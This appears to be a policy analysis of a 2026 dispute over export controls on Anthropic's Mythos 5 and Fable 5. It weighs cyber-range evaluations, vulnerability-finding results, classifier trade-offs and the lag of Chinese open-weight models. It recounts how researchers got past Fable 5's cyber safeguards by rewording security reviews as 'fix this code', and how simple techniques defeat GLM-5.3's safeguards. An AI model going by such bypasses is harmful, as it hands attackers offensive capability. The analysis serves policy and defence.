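The underlying model did offer a real gain, much larger in some skills than in others. Most of the early evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates it would take a human about 20 hours.

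AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial equipment range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower.

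Each model had only ten attempts, so chance could explain either difference. The two models also scored about the same on expert puzzles that test one skill at a time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 scored well below both, at 48.6%.

These ranges were also easier than most real targets. The model started with access to the network, no security staff responded, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

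Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day before the order, is the best independent attempt to put the evidence together. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, some people had called the two models equal because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

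Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios built by the security company Irregular, Anthropic reported success rates of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, had a success rate of 16.6%, less than half that of Mythos 5.

Epoch AI could not tell how much Mythos Preview helps people find flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. In May, after Mythos Preview arrived, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may have just searched much harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence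 that it did better than the AI tools they had used before. In general, though, Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can check whether a suspected flaw is real by writing an exploit for it.

This difference partly answers Korman's complaint that the open letter contradicted itself. A model can be much better than its rivals at building exploits and only a little better at finding flaws. The letter applied the phrase "not uniquely good" to both finding flaws and weaponising them. That was fair for finding flaws but understated the gap in weaponising them, at least for Mythos 5. Epoch AI thought that if these abilities became widely available, defenders would probably need to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Officials were right to treat the underlying model as more than another code checker.

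The distinction also helps explain why Amazon and Anthropic saw the jailbreak differently. Herzog wrote that the guardrails' most important purpose was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". By that standard, any technique that gets the model to search for flaws is worrying. Anthropic worries mainly about flaws that no other model can find and about working exploits, and Amazon's technique had produced only one exploit demonstration.

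### How the baseline moved after June

Capability gain depends on what else is available, so it can shrink even if the model doesn't change. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open-weight models were still well behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that China's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, got about as far on that range as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

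In July, CAISI and AISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models in this skill, where Mythos had stood out most. Its overall score was 32.2%, while theirs averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

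The gap had narrowed by December, at least on complete attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed 3 of 10 attacks on a range called Doing Life, while Mythos 5 completed 2. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

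In June, anyone who obtained Mythos 5 could do things that no downloadable model allowed, and by November much of that advantage was gone. We can't say all of it was gone, because the December comparison covered only whole attacks on simulated networks. A model could match Mythos 5 on those and still be worse at writing difficult exploits.

Meanwhile, the most capable closed models had far surpassed Mythos 5. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However,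 a setup error had given the model a head start, and no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards that customers face in the public version, so the result corresponds to Mythos 5 in June, not to Fable 5.

### A scale based on capability gain

Anthropic has tried to build this moving baseline into a standard. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, prepared with its Glasswing partners, has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

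- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other public models. The top score requires expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth of capability gain:** how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
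- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential may get none.

The assessor adds up the scores to reach a level, and can then raise it but never lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

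Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when in Anthropic's example no other tool could, would have been serious because it gave an attacker something unavailable elsewhere. The same jailbreak would score lower today because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker would gain nothing.

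If Anthropic's reruns are right, Amazon's jailbreak scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0. The timing of this rule therefore matters: Anthropic proposed it after the dispute, though Amazon is among the partners drafting the scale. The choice of baseline can also decide the result. An assessor who compares Fable 5 with a rival model whose safeguards are off will find less gain than one who compares it with what the rival's customers can get.

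Measuring only relative gain has a bigger problem. If three companies release equally strong models in the same month, an assessor can score a jailbreak of each one against the other two and find almost no gain, even though attackers as a group have become much more capable. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a government can't use it to judge whether the general level of publicly available hacking ability has become too high.

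### A small leak in a powerful model

Officials worried less about the flaws Amazon's researchers found than about what else might get past the same safeguards. On this view, the demonstration was a warning that the safeguards were weak, which matters more when the model is exceptionally capable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

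This has some merit, because Anthropic had never ruled out a universal jailbreak, and an attacker who obtains a working exploit keeps it after the developer closes the gap. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for that suspicion, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026).

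Anthropic replies that it had planned for small breaches. The classifiers also block many harmless requests, so a minor jailbreak should unlock only those and not the dangerous abilities. Anthropic thinks the Amazon technique unlocked only harmless requests. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research report. Fable 5 was a hosted model, so Anthropic could change its safeguards at any time, and the improved classifier was ready in under three weeks.

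If any leak in a model this capable is unacceptable, as the government's argument implies, then Fable 5 should never have gone on sale, because some jailbreaks were always likely. Yet people close to Anthropic say officials let the release go ahead. To justify acting on 12 June, officials needed evidence that Amazon's technique led towards the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, such as building difficult exploits or running a whole attack. They have told reporters that it did, but published accounts of the Amazon report suggest it did not.

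When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had announced no change to the underlying model since 12 June. The Commerce Department evidently accepted that better safeguards could make even a model as capable as Fable 5 safe enough to sell. The new classifier can't be the reason for the decision on Mythos 5, which still had few safeguards. For that model, the department was presumably relying on Anthropic's control over who could use it.

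## The case for loosening: what defenders gain and what they lose

The people who wanted the June order lifted relied on an argument with three premises:

1. Strong models help defenders more than they help attackers.
2. Controls bind defenders and not attackers.
3. Attackers have substitutes that are nearly as good.

If all three premises hold, a control on a strong model lowers security because it weakens defenders more than attackers. Whether attackers have good substitutes depends on how fast other developers catch up. Evidence on the other two comes from what defenders have done with strong models since April and from the 18 days they spent without Fable 5.

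### Why defenders might gain more

The owner of a program has its source code, can run a model over every change before release, and can fix a flaw for all users with one patch. An attacker has to find an unfixed flaw, turn it into a working exploit, and get past the target's other defences. Anthropic cites a long-held view among security professionals that responsibly published vulnerability reports help defenders more than attackers.

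The effect over several years is less clear. Stamos, who organised the open letter, raised the main uncertainty in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). Software may contain a limited number of serious flaws, in which case each fix leaves attackers fewer to find. Or each better model may uncover a new layer of flaws, and the race between attackers and defenders would continue. Stamos doubted that patching would be enough in either case, and thought defenders would also need AI to detect and respond to attacks.

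### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May, about six weeks after the programme began. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the false-alarm rate was lower than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

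The Firefox result is the most useful of these because Mozilla fixed what it found. But the result doesn't isolate the model's contribution, since Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, and by June there were better public models than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic has also run its models over more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It publishes a running count, which covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

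| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Suspected vulnerabilities that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, so the false-alarm rate was about 6%. That somewhat overstates the models' accuracy, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody else had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms had also reviewed only about one candidate in six, and the rest may have a higher false-alarm rate. Most of the reports that reached maintainers (3,225 of 5,087) were sent without the firms checking them.

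*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an outside comparison for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found more problems. Around the start of September, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its own dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

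Garrity still considers these tools very valuable for finding vulnerabilities, and they have found thousands of real flaws. But if partners' findings resemble the open-source ones, the headline figure of 10,000 serious vulnerabilities may be nearly twice the number maintainers would accept.

By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the findings they received, or under 2% of everything the models had flagged. The security expert Bruce Schneier had noticed the small number of repairs in the programme's first results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

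### Why fixing lags behind finding

The low number of patches has a fairly innocent explanation. A model can search a thousand projects at once if someone pays for the computing, but most of the later steps need a person. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report, and design a patch that doesn't break anything else. After the maintainer releases the patch, every user has to install it, and Anthropic's count of patches doesn't measure how many do.

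In May, serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says its staff now consider how many reports a maintainer already has before sending another.

The queue is growing quickly. In the roughly two months between Garrity's check and 2 November, the number of suspected vulnerabilities rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while patches rose from 421 to 629. Anthropic's models produced about 57 new candidates for every patch that maintainers released.

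Companies that repair their own code do much better. Anthropic's Claude Security tool scans customers' code and proposes fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Anthropic's programme by November. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic doesn't say how serious the customers' flaws were. But it suggests that having engineers available to make repairs matters more than having the best model to find flaws.

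All this weakens the claim that strong models favour defenders. A flaw that a defender has found but not fixed is still open, and an attacker with an equally good model can find it too. The attacker needs only one such flaw, while the maintainer has to fix them all. Finding more flaws therefore helps a volunteer-run library little until somebody pays for more fixing. The claim is still well supported for companies that have their own engineers to fix what the models find.

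Officials can also cite the backlog to argue for restrictions. Anthropic describes the present as an interim period with new risks, because people now discover flaws rapidly and patch them slowly. As the backlog grows, defenders need a longer head start, and the case for keeping the best models away from attackers in the meantime gets stronger. This is a good reason to restrict who may use Mythos 5, but not to switch it off for defenders as well, since they can't use a head start without the model.

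### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. In the autumn, security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and found two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the flaws had survived for years, and that AI helped researchers turn them into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes.

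The PHP team released emergency patches on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they could be fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as Irei (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. If so, attackers caught up fast. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began shortly after the patches were released. A surge at that point is normal because a patch shows attackers where to look. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

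By about 26 October, the attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had yet reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Reports of victims followed within days. Greig (2026) writes in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the monitoring company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations by 29 October. Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that compromised servers affiliated with the US government. The attackers had written a version of the exploit for one vendor's firewalls, which contain PHP. That version didn't give them full control, so they combined it with a flaw in Linux.

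The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls, with targets in four countries. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that intruders reached scrambled passwords and login secrets at a European government body in a separate attack that showed signs of AI agents.

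This is still a small number of victims for flaws that potentially affected over 22.6 million exposed systems. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that no attack had compromised a site running WordPress, the popular publishing software, by 30 October. Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. Perhaps it did, but a successful emergency response would also have kept the number of victims low. The count may also rise, because spies try to stay hidden.

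On balance, the PHP case supports the view that AI helps defenders more than attackers, at least when defenders find a flaw first and everyone rushes to fix it. Most software doesn't get that response. A little-known library in Anthropic's queue has no headlines, emergency team, or large operators willing to take their sites offline while they patch.

The case also supports the open letter's claim that Anthropic's models were not unique, since the researchers found these flaws with OpenAI and Google models. It is weaker evidence that this was true in June, because both companies had released better models by October.

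### Whom the June order bound

Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, summarized the second premise to SC Media: "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." This was only half right in June, because Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A criminal who had been using Fable 5 lost access at the same time as a hospital did.

The hospital could switch to another model, just as the criminal could. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the signatories wrote in their open letter that many of them used other companies' models and open-source ones every day to audit code and stage practice attacks on their own organisations.

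Capdevielle's point applies better to a licence rule that works as written than to the June shutdown, which left no working account to steal. Suppose Anthropic had been able to check nationality and had kept Fable 5 running for Americans only. An analyst at a Canadian bank would have had to apply for a licence or go without, while a criminal in the same city could have bought a stolen American account. Lawful users also switch tools more slowly, because a bank may have to approve a new supplier before sending it any source code. Controls of this kind tend to burden law-abiding people more.

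### What the 18 days cost

Other strong models stayed online, so defenders lost only the difference between the best tool and the next best.

For ordinary Fable 5 customers, that difference depended on the task. The shutdown changed nothing for cybersecurity requests that the classifiers were already diverting to Opus 4.8. But customers lost Fable 5's help with defensive work that the classifiers were supposed to allow, such as writing secure code, analysing logs, investigating break-ins and taking malware apart. Stamos thought the model had been "looking really good" for automating this kind of defensive work.

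Glasswing partners had more to lose, since Mythos 5 would do the work that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and others waited longer. However, the order did not name Mythos Preview, so any partner who could still use that version lost only the modest improvement that Mythos 5 had brought.

Anthropic's count of suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software grew by about 3,100 between 22 May and the start of September, or some 30 a day. If all of that work had stopped for 18 days, roughly 550 candidates at most would have arrived late. But in May Anthropic already had 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities that it had not yet reported, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious ones they had received. With that backlog, a pause in finding more probably delayed very few patches.

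There is little documented disruption to set against this estimate. In *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, Poireault (2026) quotes William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, who had not signed the letter, as predicting a "huge logistical problem" for Anthropic and its partners in critical industries. That was on 15 June, and no company or agency appears to have since published an account of a breach or missed flaw that it blames on the shutdown. When Hendrix asked Stamos what a security officer at a hospital or utility could no longer do, Stamos replied that they couldn't do anything with Fable 5, but named no particular task.

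Stamos also said everyone was lucky that the model had been out too briefly for customers to build it into important systems. He expected that pulling Opus 4.8 instead would have led to serious outages worldwide, because most companies have no tested fallback.

Defenders' losses must be larger than those documented, because companies rarely publicise their security troubles and the effect of finding a flaw two weeks late is hard to detect. Even allowing for that, the direct loss looks small.

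The precedent may have done more harm, because a security team that expects the government to withdraw a model without warning will hesitate to build its alarm system around that model. Stamos agreed with another security engineer, Niels Provos, that companies would now want at least an open-weight model in reserve. Setting one up and testing it takes time that the team could have spent on other defences.

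### The safety margin

Defenders regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but with a new classifier that blocks more harmless work than the old ones did. Anthropic built the classifier to satisfy the government.

A classifier in effect rates how dangerous a request looks, and Anthropic sets the threshold for blocking it. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks on purpose even though they are probably harmless. It had already made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

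Because malicious requests are rare, a stricter filter blocks many harmless requests for each additional malicious one it stops. In a hypothetical set of a million coding requests, 100 are malicious. One filter setting catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. A stricter setting catches 99 but wrongly blocks 3%, or about 30,000. The stricter setting stops nine more malicious requests but also blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones from programmers.

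Amazon's technique put Anthropic in this position. Moussouris explained in her written assessment, which iTnews quotes, that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security issues. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and that worked. Programmers make that request all the time, so a classifier that blocks the technique has to treat some very common requests as suspicious.

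Penetration testers lose the most, because Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block their core work. Anthropic also says it blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk security work, which can include looking for flaws that other models would find anyway. The classifiers may mistakenly block even the repair of a known flaw.

Requests that the classifiers block go to Opus 4.8, the model customers also used during the 18-day shutdown, so we can compare the two losses. On 1 September, 62 days after Fable 5 returned, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would now see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. If the classifiers diverted more than about 29% of a defender's work during those 62 days (18 divided by 62), the defender lost more to them than to the shutdown.

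Most customers were affected far less. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, though it gave no figure for how much the July classifier added. The export control therefore hurt the average customer much more than the safeguards did, though the reverse was probably true for a penetration tester. This comparison includes all of Fable 5's classifiers, most of which were in place before the order, so we can't attribute all the harm they did to the deal that ended the order.

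The blocking annoyed enough people to matter commercially. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic later reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, though it kept a wide safety margin because the newer model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

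### The tension in the open letter

Korman's complaint that the open letter contradicts itself also bears on how much the order hurt defenders. Defenders lost a lot only if Mythos-class models are far better than other models, and in that case attackers would gain a lot from them too. The size of the gap between the models therefore can't show by itself that the order did more harm than good.

People who distrust Anthropic's marketing disagree about how much better Mythos is than other models. Schneier wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Stamos called Mythos "almost certainly the best model out there for finding bugs", though not unbeatable. He thought it was especially good at writing working exploits.

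The best answer to Korman is that defenders and attackers use these models differently. Stamos argued that AI had overtaken human bug-finders a year earlier, with models around the level of Opus 4.5, largely because it was cheaper, faster and easier to run in bulk. He would still choose a handful of human experts over any model, but they are very expensive and take weeks or months to find one bug. If speed, cost and scale matter most, a slightly better model is much more valuable to a defender who uses it thousands of times a month than to an attacker who needs it to work once.

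Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large company's model reports 2,000 suspected flaws a month and an engineer needs two hours to rule out each false alarm. A better model that cuts the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10% saves 400 hours a month, the work of two or three people. The same improvement saves four hours for an attacker who checks 20 suspected flaws to find one way in. The defender saves a hundred times as many hours, and saves them on checking, the task for which people have the least time.

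This is a good reply, but it doesn't apply to every attacker. Criminal groups that scan the whole internet for weak systems also work in bulk and would make similar savings. Cost can also favour attackers. Stamos said that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had spent roughly a million dollars running Mythos over its own code, which an intelligence service can afford more easily than a hospital can. The reply is also about routine work, but Mythos was furthest ahead in writing exploits, where an attacker may want only one success.

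Small savings could make a real difference to a security team over a year of daily use, but they come to very little over 18 days. According to iTnews, the signatories described the controls as unilateral disarmament of Western defenders. That greatly overstates what defenders lost between 12 June and 1 July, though it would be a reasonable fear about a permanent ban on the best models.

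## Whether adversaries get equivalent tools anyway

The third premise of the case for loosening was that attackers have substitutes nearly as good as the models that export controls withhold. According to the open letter, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Later measurements support that, with the lag on cyber tasks in 2026 usually between four and seven months.

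Export controls can help even if adversaries eventually get equivalent tools, though people often infer otherwise. A control that attackers get round after half a year has still delayed them by half a year, which is useful if defenders spend that time fixing flaws. The value of a control therefore depends on how long the lag is, how much of it the control causes, and what defenders can do in the meantime.

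### The gap in months

Evaluators usually look for an older American model that scores about the same as a new Chinese one, then count the months between their releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies this method to a model from Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai. CAISI had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises the results. AISI, the British institute, measures only cyber skills.

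Two estimates come from outside government. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks.

| Chinese model | Ability measured | Lag behind the best US models | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI, in Digital Watch |
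| GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber (whole attacks) | About 5 months | AISI |

The overall lag seems to have fallen from eight months to three, but Raschka and CAISI used different tests, which may account for some of the drop. The cyber figures show no clear trend within 2026. AISI thinks the gap has stayed about the same since July, after narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

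Developers' own claims are less reliable. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the shutdown of Fable 5, and rated its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also credited it with matching models like Opus 4.8 at agentic work. CAISI then found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, whose questions Zhipu could not have trained on.

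A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability. American developers made a large jump in the spring, so a model four months behind in June was still at the level before that jump. On ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into exploits, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 did somewhat better in July. But NIST reported that it achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, for none of the 41 flaws, while the top American models did so for 20 on average.

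In June, no downloadable model could replace Mythos 5 for writing exploits. By the end of the summer, that may no longer have been true. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but an outside test supports their judgment. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

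The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited GLM-5.3 in a joint November report and concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. A five-month lead is only slightly shorter, and Barry's broader index still puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind. The committees have a better point about how capable the followers have become, because even if the lag stays constant, rapid progress by the leader still gives everyone much stronger tools every few months.

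Closed models remain more dependable than open ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes their lead more to staying on course through a long operation and recovering from setbacks than to knowledge of hacking. GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

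An attacker can partly make up for an unreliable model by trying more often. AISI estimated in July that one long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus 4.6 attempt would therefore cover about 70 with DeepSeek's model, but those aren't equivalent to one Opus attempt because DeepSeek's model also got less far. Repeated attempts work best where nobody notices the failures, which is probably more likely at a small business than at a bank.

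### Published weights

The largest route to strong tools is published weights, which adversaries can get without evading export controls. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

GLM-5.3's safeguards add little protection. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The House committees estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards entirely would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

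Criminals are already using such models. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the committees say the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If that is right, the attacker did serious damage without an American model.

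Some open weights come from the United States. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a Reuters investigation which found that Chinese research institutions linked to the military used Meta's openly available Llama model to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. But the best American open models are now behind the best Chinese ones. On 3 December, Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice the lag of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker would gain little from choosing Ergo.

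China could in principle narrow this route itself, and on 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so GLM-5.3 and anything else already published would stay available. It would also give other open-source exports simpler licensing, and it does not cover access through websites and apps.

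The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, criminals elsewhere would wait longer for strong open-weight models, but China's own intelligence services would not. The two groups already wait different lengths of time. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and published the weights in November, so people inside the company had it at least a month before an anonymous hacker could run a private copy. AISI's figures describe the hacker's wait, and a Chinese government agency's wait could be shorter.

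### Distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, matters to this argument because it could make the controls on chips less effective.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers.

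That is strong evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't show how much Chinese developers gained. The committees wrote that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models, and an unnamed US official told Reuters in November that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

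A direct test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models and compare the results. Nobody in the dispute appears to have published such a test, so the evidence is indirect.

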